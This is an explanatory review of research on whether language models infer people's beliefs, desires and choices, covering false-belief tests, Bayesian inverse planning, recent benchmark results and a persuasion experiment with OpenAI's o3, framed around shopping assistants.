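# How well language models understand what people want

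## What it takes to understand what a person wants

Large language models are computer programs that learn to write text from enormous collections of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and many companies now use such assistants to talk with customers. An assistant's usefulness in this role depends a good deal on whether it can work out what the customer believes, intends, prefers and is likely to buy.

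Suppose a father types, "Find me a good laptop for my daughter." To answer well, the assistant has to infer his beliefs and intentions. He may think that any laptop will run the games his daughter plays, and he may mean to buy tonight or only to look around. The assistant also has to infer both his preferences and his daughter's from very little, since he will pay for the laptop and she will use it. It should notice that details such as her age and his budget are missing. Researchers call a request "underspecified" when it leaves out something the assistant needs in order to answer well, and they use the term "preference elicitation" for asking the user about it. The assistant also has to predict his choices, such as which of three laptops he would pick. All of this helps him only if it changes what the assistant does, for example by leading it to ask a question first or drop a laptop from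 the list.

Here, "understanding" a customer means being able to do these things. One can study everything above without knowing whether a language model has any conscious experience of understanding.

### Theory of mind

In psychology, theory of mind now usually means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to other people and using them to explain and predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in an article about a chimpanzee, where it meant the ability to ascribe states such as wanting, knowing or guessing to oneself and to other creatures. They called this a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, only infer them, and because the inferences can be used to predict what others will do.

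Their fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, Sarah, watched thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung from the ceiling or lay outside the bars. She then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. Sarah chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three mistakes came on the same problem, in which the actor had to take heavy cement blocks out of a box.

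Premack and Woodruff admitted that this first experiment could not settle what Sarah understood. She may have grasped that the actor wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. She may have recognised a familiar sequence, having reached for things all her life, and picked the picture that completed it. She may also have put herself in the actor's place and chosen what she would have done. To test for this last possibility, they proposed checking whether the animal's choices stay the same whoever the actor is, which would mean it is answering for itself. The same check is useful for shopping assistants, because one that offers everyone the most popular laptop will please a fair number of fathers without using any information about them.

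Later psychologists wanted a test that nobody could pass just by knowing the facts, and the false-belief task became the standard one. In the version that Leslie (2000) describes, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Ann moves the marble to a box. Children are then asked where Sally will look when she comes back. The right answer is the basket, and Leslie points out that reaching it takes both Sally's desire and her belief. She looks for the marble because she wants it, and she looks in the basket because she thinks it is still there. Children younger than four or five typically say she will look in the box, where the marble really is.

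The task can show whether a child tracks Sally's belief only because that belief is false. If Ann had left the marble alone, a child who tracked Sally's belief and a child who knew only where the marble was would give the same answer. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes a variant in which a bag labeled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the question is what someone who has not looked inside will believe. Shoppers often have false beliefs too. A father who thinks his discount code still works will put the more expensive laptop in his basket, and an assistant that knows only that the code expired yesterday has no reason to expect that.

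Saying that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket is explicit theory of mind. Using that belief to predict where she will walk, or to judge whether she acted sensibly, is applied theory of mind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also distinguishes predicting another agent's mental states or behaviour from adapting one's own behaviour to that prediction, and calls the latter functional theory of mind. Customers mostly need functional theory of mind. An assistant that could tell a researcher about the father's mistaken belief in the code doesn't help him if it never mentions the mistake to him.

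### Beliefs, desires and preferences

Everyday words for mental states overlap in meaning, but customer researchers need to distinguish beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is what a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A desire is something the person wants to be the case, and an intention is what the person has decided to do. A father might want his daughter to do well at school, believe a laptop will help, and intend to buy one before term starts.

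A preference is a ranking of options. For example, a person might prefer a light laptop to a fast one. Utility turns this ranking into numbers, say 7 for the light laptop and 5 for the fast one, which can also express how strongly the person prefers the light one. These numbers can be useful for predicting what people will do even if people don't have them in mind.

An observer can learn about people's preferences from what they say they would choose (stated preferences) or from what they choose when they have to give something up (revealed preferences). A person may say in a survey that they would pay extra for a laptop that is easy to repair, and then buy the cheapest one. Economists have traditionally trusted the purchase more, because people give up nothing by saying they would pay extra.

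Purchases can also mislead. Suppose someone buys a heavy laptop because the shop's page did not list the weight. We learn very little from this choice about how he feels about heavy laptops, because he did not know he was choosing one. Inferring a preference from a choice requires an assumption about what the person believed at the time. Someone who watched Sally walk to the empty basket, without considering that she believed the marble was still there, might conclude that she did not want it.

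A language model that reproduces survey answers has matched people's stated preferences, but it may still be badly wrong about what people actually buy.

### From actions to mental states

The standard way to reason from what people do to what they think or want is Bayes' rule:

P(state | action) ∝ P(action | state) × P(state)

The left side is the probability that a person is in some mental state, given what the person did. The first term on the right is the probability that someone in that state would act this way. The last term, the prior, is how likely the state was before the person acted. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the probabilities, one multiplies the two terms for each candidate state, then scales the products so that they add up to one.

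Suppose the assistant starts with a 30% probability that the daughter will carry the laptop to school every day and a 70% probability that it will stay on a desk. The father then asks how heavy it is. If 60% of fathers in the first situation would ask this, and 10% in the second, multiplying each starting probability by the matching percentage gives 0.18 and 0.07. Dividing each product by their sum gives a 72% probability that she will carry the laptop and a 28% probability that it will stay on a desk.

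*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) proposed that people estimate the probabilities of actions by assuming that others are roughly rational and tend to take efficient routes to their goals, given what they believe. This assumption gives a forward model, from goals to actions, and Bayes' rule inverts it to infer goals from actions. The paper opens with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be erratic, or have changed her mind, or have finished an errand and set off for the next place. The action fits all three explanations, so choosing between them depends heavily on the prior, which is how likely each one was before she turned. In the paper's first experiment, 16 people watched animated figures move through simple mazes and rated which of three goals each figure was heading for. A version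 of the model that let goals change along the way matched their ratings best.

That model assumed that the figure could see everything. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a model that drops this assumption and infers beliefs and desires together, representing beliefs as probabilities over possible states of the world and desires as utilities. In the paper's example, a hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, finds a Lebanese truck on the far side, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watched this judged that he liked Mexican food best and had expected a Mexican truck around the corner, although none was there that day.

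A rule such as "people want what they move towards" cannot give that answer. The 2017 article calls such rules cue-based because they go straight from visible signs to a conclusion. A shop that shows you more of whatever you last clicked on is using a cue-based rule. The article calls the alternative model-based because the observer has a model of how mental states cause actions and uses it to work backwards from a person's actions to their mental states.

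Before doing these calculations, researchers often have to list the possible mental states by hand, as *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) points out. That is easy with three food trucks, but nobody has such a list for the father and his laptop. This is one reason researchers are interested in language models, which can at least propose candidates. Gelpí and colleagues use a language model to suggest hypotheses and estimate how likely each action would be if each hypothesis were true, then weigh the hypotheses using Bayes' rule.

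### From preferences to choices

When the action is a choice between two products, the forward model usually takes the form of the logit choice rule:

P(choose A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities of the two options, and β measures how reliably the person picks the option he values more. If β is zero, he picks each option half the time. If A's utility is higher by 1, he picks A about 73% of the time when β is 1 and about 95% of the time when β is 3. As β grows without limit, the probability that he picks the option he values less approaches zero.

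The rule is the two-option case of a more general one. In the chapter *Social cognition*, the probability of choosing an option is the exponential of its utility divided by the sum of the exponentials of the utilities of all available options. With only A and B available, this reduces to the formula above with β set to 1. The chapter also treats an option's utility as the sum of the utilities of its features, so a laptop's utility is the sum of the utilities of its weight, battery and price. Economists call the general rule the multinomial logit, and according to *Evaluating the Inverse Decision-Making Approach to Preference Learning*, they have used it widely to infer consumers' preferences from their choices. Daniel McFadden won a Nobel prize for work in this area.

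If the mental state is a set of utilities and the action is a purchase, the logit rule gives the term P(action | state) in Bayes' rule. We can then infer what people value from what they bought.

This rule has two limitations. First, choices reveal only the product of β and the utility gap. A father who picks the lighter laptop 90% of the time may care a lot about weight but choose somewhat carelessly, or care half as much but choose more carefully, with twice the β. Researchers therefore often fix β at some value and measure utilities relative to it. Second, the rule treats every departure from the best option as random. If misleading discounts repeatedly fool a buyer, his mistakes are systematic, and a model that fits this rule to his purchases will treat those mistakes as preferences.

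### What a language model may have learned

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, text prediction, the program processes enormous amounts of writing and adjusts its internal numbers to give a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. In preference training, developers then adjust the model to produce answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly. Many recent models, known as reasoning models, also go through reasoning training, which rewards them for writing out intermediate steps that lead to correct answers. None of these stages has to target theory of mind explicitly. But human writing is full of people who act on what they believe and want, and keeping track of where Sally thinks the marble is makes it easier to predict the next line of her story. Text prediction could therefore produce a working model of people. A large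 store of familiar patterns would also lower the prediction error, because the same writing contains the Sally story many times over and a vast number of reviews by parents who bought laptops. Preference training could reinforce either one, because raters may reward an answer that fits the customer and also one that only sounds as if it does.

The same problem arose with Sarah. Premack and Woodruff thought both explanations could apply. In very familiar situations, they wrote, expectations rest on existing associations, and theories come in when the situation is new. If the same is true of language models, tests on well-known stories will provide little evidence of whether a model relies on associations or theories.

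Hu and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement about theory of mind in language models comes from confusing whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They give the example of a program that looks up every product in a table, which gives the right answers without having learned to multiply. On their reading, most of the positive findings show matching answers, while most of the negative ones come from altered tests that probe the computation behind them, so both sets of findings can be correct.

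Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, define theory of mind as a causal model of how mental states produce behaviour, whether or not it works the way the human one does. In their account, such a model should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically. It should also carry over from one setting to another, so an assistant that can tell what a concern about weight means for choosing a laptop can also tell what it means for choosing a suitcase. Finally, its predictions should agree with its explanations. If it infers from a purchase that the father cares about weight, it should also predict that a father who cares about weight would make that purchase.

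For common requests, a large enough table of past customers would probably serve a shop as well as understanding what they want. But an assistant that relies on the table may fail a father whose situation is not in it, and a high score on familiar cases doesn't show how the assistant will respond to him.

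## Written tests of reading beliefs and intentions

Most research on theory of mind in language models uses written tests. A researcher gives the model a short story, asks what a character thinks or will do next, and counts the correct answers. The tests are cheap to run, and researchers can also give them to people for comparison. But researchers have disagreed since 2023 about what a correct answer means.

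### The early dispute

In February 2023 Michal Kosinski posted a paper titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*. He tested several models on variations of the classic false-belief stories and concluded that the best performed about as well as nine-year-old children. *ToMBench* (2024), a later collection of such tests, credits him with finding remarkably high scores for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A journal published his paper in 2024 under a more cautious title, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*.

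Tomer Ullman replied the same month in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023). He made small changes to Kosinski's examples that should not confuse anyone who understands how beliefs work. The model he tested, from the GPT-3 family, then got the altered examples wrong.

One of his alterations made a container transparent. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) includes a new version of it. A see-through cardboard shoe box is labelled "nike shoes" but holds children's toys. Jake, who has never seen the box before, finds it and reads the label. He believes it contains toys because he can see them. With an ordinary cardboard box, he would believe it contained shoes.

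The ordinary and see-through versions share almost all their words. A model that has learned how such stories usually go (a misleading label, then a newcomer who reads it) will answer "shoes" to both, while a model that keeps track of what Jake can see will change its answer for the see-through version. Ullman's small alterations mattered because both models give the same answer to the ordinary version.

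Models that pass these tests also pose a dilemma for psychologists, according to *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025). Psychologists must either accept that these models have theory of mind or reconsider whether the tests are valid, including what they show about children.

Failures are also hard to interpret. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-container story in small steps, each testing a different explanation for the errors. Their results suggest that models often fail to make the common-sense inference that a person who sees a transparent container will recognise what is in it. A model might therefore reason well about beliefs and still be wrong about Jake, because it fails to infer that he saw the toys.

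In 2024, Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human participants on many established tests. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 matched people on false beliefs and did better on irony and other non-literal language. However, the tests came from earlier publications, and its training data probably included many of them.

### Reasoning models on old and altered stories

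De Haan and colleagues gave both kinds of story to reasoning models released in 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Grok-3-mini and a version of Anthropic's Claude. They ran Claude once with its reasoning on and once with it off. A model earned full marks only if both its answer and its explanation were right, and half marks if it came close or corrected itself when asked why.

All the models did well on the classic tests, and every one got full marks on the Sally-Anne story. Only Grok-3-mini made mistakes on a harder version about what one character thinks another believes, scoring 0.67 out of 1. In the Strange Stories test, all the models understood the lies, jokes, white lies, pretence and misunderstandings, and GPT-5 also made no mistakes on sarcasm and double bluff. In 2023, most models scored below children aged seven to ten on some of these tests.

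The newly written alterations were harder. De Haan and colleagues asked two questions about each of seven stories, for a maximum of 14 points. Claude with reasoning scored 10, GPT-5 scored 9.5, R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9 each, and Claude without reasoning scored 7. Most of the points the reasoning models lost were on two stories that no model passed.

In one of these, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to the top of a suitcase. Adu comes back into the room. Where will he look for the flower? The intended answer is the suitcase, since the flower is in plain view. Claude went through the events in order, noted that Adu had missed the move, called the story "a classic false belief task" and answered that he would look on the chest. In the other story, the flower moves from a transparent bag of water to an aquarium, and most models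 made the same mistake.

De Haan and colleagues suspect that people picture the room and notice the flower at once, while a model has to work out from the words that Adu would see it. The reasoning models did well on the story about Jake's shoe box, which states outright that you can see what is inside, whereas the flower stories leave the reader to infer what Adu can see. This contrast fits the explanation, and also what Pi and colleagues found. De Haan and colleagues did not try the new stories on people, so it is less clear how people would do. Both flower stories end by saying that Adu does not know what happened while he was away, which might mislead some people as well.

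De Haan and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning training makes models more reliable at finding answers they could already reach, without giving them a new way of thinking about minds. In one example, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it, labels it "nike shoes" and then reads the label. Claude, with reasoning off, answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it changed its answer and explained that Jake would remember what he had put there. Claude evidently had the relevant knowledge but had not used it the first time. The evidence for the hypothesis is limited, because the tests contain few stories and Claude with reasoning switched off is not the same as Claude before reasoning training.

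They also reprint some older, less reassuring results from a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories, in which some characters hold false beliefs and others hold true ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions correctly and 80.5% of the true-belief ones. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview answered all the false-belief questions correctly, but only 36% of the true-belief ones. Its average was higher, but it had largely replaced one error with the opposite one, treating true beliefs as false. A shopping assistant with the same tendency might treat the father from the previous section as mistaken about his discount code even though he had checked it that morning. The newer models make the same error in the flower stories, where Adu has no false belief once he has looked around the room.

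### The curse of knowledge

A logically correct answer may not predict what customers will do, because people make mistakes about each other's beliefs. One well-studied mistake is the "curse of knowledge", in which knowing a fact makes people overestimate how likely others are to know it or act on it. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested OpenAI's models for it in a workshop paper collected in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026).

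In one story, Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out to play. Her sister Beth moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all four containers. The model has to give the probability that Alice will look first in each one. Alice always believes the violin is in the blue container, and the conditions differ only in what the model is told about where Beth moved it. In the first condition, Beth moves the violin to an unnamed container. In the second, she moves it to the red one, which ends up where the blue one used to stand, so looking there is an understandable mistake. In the third, she moves it to the purple one, which stands somewhere else.

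Yongsatianchot ran 1,350 trials on GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. GPT-5 put the chance that Alice would look in the blue container at about 100% in every condition. GPT-4o put it at only 43% when the story did not name the container the violin had been moved to, and at about 77% when it did. GPT-4o-mini put it between 12% and 35%, and seemed to be estimating where the violin was instead of where Alice would look.

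Adults who had done the same task in a 2007 study gave estimates of between 59% and 71% for the blue container. Knowing which container really held the violin raised their estimate for that container by 11 percentage points, and by a further 15 when it stood where the blue one had been. GPT-5's answers showed no such effect.

Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict how people would answer. GPT-5 predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, closer to people's actual answers than its own answer was, but still too high. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned that people's own knowledge would distort their estimates, but its predictions underestimated the effect. A company that used GPT-5 to predict how shoppers judge each other, for example what a father thinks his daughter knows about laptops, might get predictions that understate this bias. These results cover only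 one bias in one task, and the human figures are almost twenty years old.

### The beliefs behind a correct answer

A story usually involves many more beliefs than the one a test asks about. Suppose Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly predict that Bob will look in the box, but also treat Bob as knowing that Alice believes the ball is in the basket. Bob cannot know this, because he didn't see the move. The usual question about where he will look would not reveal the mistake.

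Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026), in *OmniToM*, therefore asked models to write out everyone's beliefs. They used 895 short stories from ToMBench and a reference list of 22,343 statements, covering both facts in the stories and characters' beliefs. In the first task a model had to extract these statements itself. The score, called F1, combines precision P (the share of the model's statements that match the reference list) with recall R (the share of the reference list that the model recovers):

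F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

A model can't score well by listing only a few safe beliefs, which lowers recall, or by listing every belief imaginable, which lowers precision. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an F1 of about 62%. Models were better at extracting plain facts from the stories than at saying which characters knew them.

In the second task, the models had to label the statements they were given, for example as true or false, or as private or shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate, at 86% overall. Who had access to a piece of information was among the hardest things to label, and models got between 56% and 75% right. This matters in a shop, for example when the assistant has seen the line about return shipping but the customer hasn't.

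Skill at extracting beliefs was also only loosely related to ordinary test scores. Google's Gemma-3 27B came second in extraction but last of nine models on ToMBench's multiple-choice questions about the same stories. Bawatneh and colleagues also found cases where a model answered every question about a story correctly but still treated a character as knowing about something that had happened in his absence.

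The extraction scores need some caution because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reference lists and GPT-5 decided which statements matched. When Bawatneh and colleagues checked Claude against lists that people had written for 21 other stories, it scored only 73%, even with more detailed instructions than the tested models received. Replacing GPT-5 with Meta's Llama-3.3 70B as the judge raised the scores by 14 to 19 points. The order of the models changed little, so the ranking is more trustworthy than individual scores such as Gemini's 62% for beliefs.

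### From recognising a belief to predicting behaviour

Correctly identifying what someone believes is only useful to an assistant if it can work out what follows from that belief. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests this with short everyday stories in which a character lacks some information. Each story comes with three questions about what the character knows, what the character will do, and whether the character's behaviour makes sense.

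Here is an invented story in this format. A laptop in a sealed box has a cracked screen, and a father takes the box to the till. Does he know that the screen is cracked? Will he pay for the laptop or ask for another one? If he pays, is that reasonable? He doesn't know about the crack, so he will pay, and paying is reasonable. The first question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. Someone who answered the first question correctly would find the second easy.

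SimpleToM reported a "jarring gap" in the leading models of 2024 between explicit theory of mind, which is recognising a character's mental state, and applied theory of mind, which is using that state to predict or judge the character's behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) measured the gap in three small models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, recognised the character's mental state 99.4% of the time, but predicted the behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time and judged it correctly 26.2% of the time. Its average over all the questions was 51.5%, which doesn't show how much its scores differed between the three kinds of question.

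Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A model that scores 28.9% therefore picks the wrong answer more often than it would by guessing. The most likely reason is that it uses facts from the story that the character doesn't know. The story states that the screen is cracked, so the model predicts that the character will ask for another laptop, as someone who knew about the crack would.

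Reminding Llama of the character's mental state before asking about the behaviour raised its score from 28.9% to 63.2%. Adding a little extra training on a similar question with its answer raised it to 69.7%. So part of the problem was that Llama did not use what it had recognised. A company could try the same remedy by having its assistant write down what the customer knows before it replies. But even with the reminder, Llama was still wrong more than a third of the time. When Saxena and colleagues showed Llama a solved example instead of the reminder, its behaviour predictions improved to 66%, but its judgements of whether the behaviour was reasonable fell to 14%.

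The size of the gap also depends on the test. With two other sets of stories, Saxena and colleagues found gaps of less than nine points, and in one case a model did better on the harder, applied questions. Results from small models also can't show whether the strongest models still have the problem.

*DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on real conversations between people: counselling sessions, emotional support chats, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. In the first task, a model read part of a conversation and chose which of four descriptions fitted a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust in the other person. In the second, the model saw a correct description of all six but not the conversation, and chose which of four continuations had really followed.

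| Model | Recognising mental states | Forecasting the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |

The ranges cover the three kinds of conversation. GPT-5 shows an extreme gap between recognising mental states and predicting behaviour from them, but Gemini 3 Pro has mostly closed it, so the gap is not inevitable in language models. Yadav and colleagues add that RecToM, a 2026 test, also found this gap in leading models. RecToM uses conversations in which people recommend things to each other, which are closer to those in a shop.

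There are good reasons to be cautious about GPT-5's 15%. Like Llama's score on SimpleToM, it is below what guessing would give, so something about the wrong continuations must have led the model to choose them. GPT-4o wrote these to resemble the real one, and they may have matched the wording of the mental descriptions more closely than people's actual replies did. The human checkers also agreed much less about the forecasting questions than about the recognition questions, so Yadav and colleagues discarded almost half of the forecasting questions. A professional counsellor who tried 20 of the remaining questions did get them all right. A second expert, who was one of the paper's authors, got 80% of the same questions right, as did Gemini 3 Pro.

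The recognition scores are also a little odd. Untrained people got only 24–32% of those questions right, hardly better than guessing, although the professional checkers had agreed closely on the answers. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to people losing concentration over long texts. If so, the comparison is weak evidence about whether models are better than humans at reading people.

To check whether Gemini 3 Pro had memorised the conversations, the researchers replaced the mental descriptions with contradictory ones, so that "none of the above" became the right answer. Gemini chose it 80–95% of the time, which counts against memorisation. But Mistral 24B, a small model, chose it at least 97% of the time, after getting only 5–8% of the original questions right. A model can evidently do well on this check just by being ready to reject all the options. Google withdrew the preview of Gemini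 3 Pro in March 2026, so other researchers can no longer repeat the test on it.

### Training data, shortcuts and adaptation

A test is contaminated when a model's training data contain it, as is surely true of the Sally-Anne story. The problem goes beyond memorised answers. Yongsatianchot found that in 46–62% of cases, GPT-5's written reasoning about how people would do on the violin task referred to research findings, often figures from simpler experiments with two containers. Claude's remark about a classic false-belief task shows that a model can also recognise the type of test, which in that case led it to the wrong answer. New stories help for a while, and De Haan and colleagues wrote theirs for this reason, but they also printed them in their paper, so later models may be trained on them.

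A new story can still contain a shortcut. *ToMBench* compares the problem to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people watching him. Yadav and colleagues made an easier version of their forecasting task by taking the wrong continuations from unrelated conversations, so that a model could find the right one by its topic. On the counselling sessions, GPT-5's score rose from 15% to 95%. The easy version alone would have made GPT-5 look excellent at forecasting what people say next.

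The best way to guard against memorized answers and simple shortcuts is to write stories in pairs, like those with the ordinary and the see-through shoe box, where a small change should alter the answer. If a model handles many new pairs correctly, its success is hard to explain in either of those ways. It has then shown that it can work out beliefs from a short text in which someone else has already put the relevant facts, though customers rarely supply them so neatly.

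Riemer and colleagues raise a more basic objection in *Position* (2024). They argue that written tests measure whether a model can predict what someone thinks or does, which they call literal theory of mind. Adapting to others, which they call functional theory of mind, is usually what matters when dealing with them. Even DialToM's forecasting task, which Yadav and colleagues call functional, tests prediction rather than adaptation to another person.

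Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games in which each player picks a move and a table gives the payoffs. The models' partners followed very simple strategies, such as always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors. Against that partner, a player with literal theory of mind predicts rock, and a player with functional theory of mind plays paper. The models sometimes predicted their partner's moves well but responded poorly, and the reverse also happened.

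A low score on a written test is not conclusive either. An assistant might do badly on stories about Sally and Adu and still learn, over a few messages, to stop showing heavy laptops to a father who keeps rejecting them.

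## Experiments on whether models link mental states to actions

Written tests mark each answer separately, so a model can do well on them even if its answers contradict each other. A model might predict that a father who cares how much a laptop weighs will buy the lighter of two, but conclude from the same purchase that weight doesn't matter to him.

Muchovej and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a model uses the same theory to predict actions and to explain them, even if that theory is not a human one. A model that predicts people will pick fruit they dislike would pass if it also infers that someone who picks apples dislikes them.

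### Fruit in containers and films at a festival

Jason stands in the corner of a room beside a closed box. A covered basket sits in the opposite corner, about fifty steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason can't see inside, but he has a belief about what each one contains, and he may be wrong. He likes both fruits or only one of them. Which container will he open?

This world is small enough to test every case. Nine possible combinations of contents, nine combinations of beliefs and three sets of likes make 243 cases. In November 2024, Muchovej and colleagues gave all of them to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They recorded the probabilities the model assigned to "box" and "basket" as its next word, which gave them a complete table of GPT-4o's predictions of how people will act.

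A sensible person takes fruit from the box unless he thinks it holds only the kind he dislikes. Muchovej and colleagues wrote a program that follows this rule, along with simpler programs that ignore beliefs, desires or the length of the walk. GPT-4o agreed most with the full program. The rule gives the answer "box" in 85% of cases, so a program that always chooses "box" would usually match it, but GPT-4o agreed less with that program. Up to this point, the model seemed to combine beliefs, desires and effort much as people do.

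The second version of the experiment has the same structure but a different story. The character is at a foreign film festival, where one film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90. The films are action, romance or both, and he has beliefs about each. Waiting replaces walking. Each fruit case has an exact film counterpart, so a model with one general theory should give matching answers.

GPT-4o's predictions for the two versions matched only loosely, with a correlation of .48, where 1 would mean that one set perfectly predicts the other. Muchovej and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, telling GPT-4o what the character did and asking what he believed or liked. Its inferences about beliefs matched fairly well across the two versions, with a correlation of .78. The correlation was only .18 for desires, and .39 when the model had to infer both at once.

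A difference in wording between the two versions may have lowered these figures. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the experiments, prints the prompts. The question in the fruit version is which container the character *would* take fruit from, while the question in the film version is which screening he *should* go to. What he should do arguably depends on which film is really showing, which the prompt also states. This could be why the program with the second-highest agreement with GPT-4o in the film version was one that ignores beliefs. The wording can't explain the low correlation for desires, because those questions have the same form in both versions.

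The last test stays within a single version. It uses Bayes' rule to work out what the model's own predictions imply about beliefs and desires, then compares this with the model's direct inferences. Suppose Jason thinks the box holds oranges and the basket holds apples, and he walks to the basket. Imagine that GPT-4o had predicted this action with a probability of 10% if he likes both fruits, 90% if he likes only apples and 5% if he likes only oranges. If all three preferences were equally likely beforehand, these predictions imply a probability of about 86% that he likes only apples. The researchers then ask GPT-4o directly what Jason likes. If it uses the same theory for prediction and inference, its answer should also be close to 86%.

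They made this comparison for 162 questions about desires, 54 about beliefs and 18 about both. With the fruit, the implied and the direct answers showed no positive correlation. With the films, the correlation was .57 for desires, .03 for beliefs and .13 for both together. (The margin of error printed beside the last figure doesn't include it, so one of the two must be a misprint.)

Muchovej and colleagues also tried a more forgiving check, because a model might be consistent without following Bayes' rule. They gave GPT-4o the belief or desire it had inferred and tested whether it now predicted the action it had just explained. With the films, it did so 81–89% of the time. They had expected close to 100% and counted this as a failure. However, some of the questions have no good answer. If Jason believes that the box beside him holds both fruits, no preference would explain a fifty-step walk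 to the basket, so even a sensible observer would score below 100%. These cases probably also add noise to the Bayesian comparison, which has to rescale probabilities that are all close to zero.

GPT-4o clearly falls well short of having a single theory that works for both prediction and inference. But Muchovej and colleagues' conclusion that its predictions and inferences are unrelated is too strong, given the .57 for desires and the results of the looser check. They expect other models to do no better, though they tested none. Their method needs the probability of each possible next word, which they could not get for Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Most experiments on newer models instead give the model something to do.

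### Persuading a program and persuading people

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader chats with a target who has to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario the proposals concern AI policy, and each affects safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each of the three outcomes.

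Moore and colleagues set up the games so that telling the target everything fails. At first the target prefers the wrong proposal. Two of the facts it doesn't know would lead it to the persuader's favourite, and the other two would lead it to the third proposal, so the persuader has to work out which facts to mention. The persuader can see what the target knows and values in half of the games, and has to ask in the other half.

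A persuader could also win by luck. If it reveals n facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of mentioning both helpful facts and neither harmful one is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding the two harmful facts n times in a row. The part in brackets is the probability that both helpful facts come up among the seven that remain. The result peaks at about 7.5%, with six disclosures.

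In the first experiment, the target was a simple program that answered questions truthfully, treated everything it was told as true, and always picked the proposal that best fit its values and information. It gave information only when asked, and flattery and eloquence had no effect on it. In the second experiment, people played the target and received a bonus for choosing well according to values the researchers had assigned them. In the third, people decided according to their own views. The persuaders were either people recruited online or the April 2025 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table gives the share of games in which the target chose the persuader's proposal.

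| Target | o3, states shown | o3, states hidden | People, states shown | People, states hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 65% | 6% | 22% | 29% |
| People with assigned values | 66% | 51% | 35% | 34% |
| People with their own views | 94% | 43% | 54% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did very well when it could see what the target knew and valued, and no better than chance when it couldn't. People did moderately well either way. They gained nothing from seeing the target's states, probably because working out the right combination of facts is hard for them even with all the information. o3 can work this out easily, but it has difficulty finding out what the target knows and values.

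In the conversations, o3 asked too few questions and revealed too many facts. When the program's states were hidden, people asked it an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts, though only two could help and two would do harm. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that people model the target as a mind whose beliefs cause its choices, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and arguments. They also list other explanations, including weak planning over several steps and a poor fit with a partner that never volunteers anything. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but any of them would be a problem for an assistant whose customer says little.

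With human targets, o3 no longer needed to ask questions. In the second experiment it asked only 0.4 per game when the states were hidden, and still won 51% of the time. People often mention what they care about without being asked, so the persuader has less to find out. When two proposals look equally good, a person may also go along with what the other side seems to want, whereas the program stays with its first choice. The assigned values make it possible to check whether o3 simply misled people, and it seems that it did not. Human targets almost never chose anything worse for themselves than the program would have chosen with the same information, and in 19% of games they chose something better.

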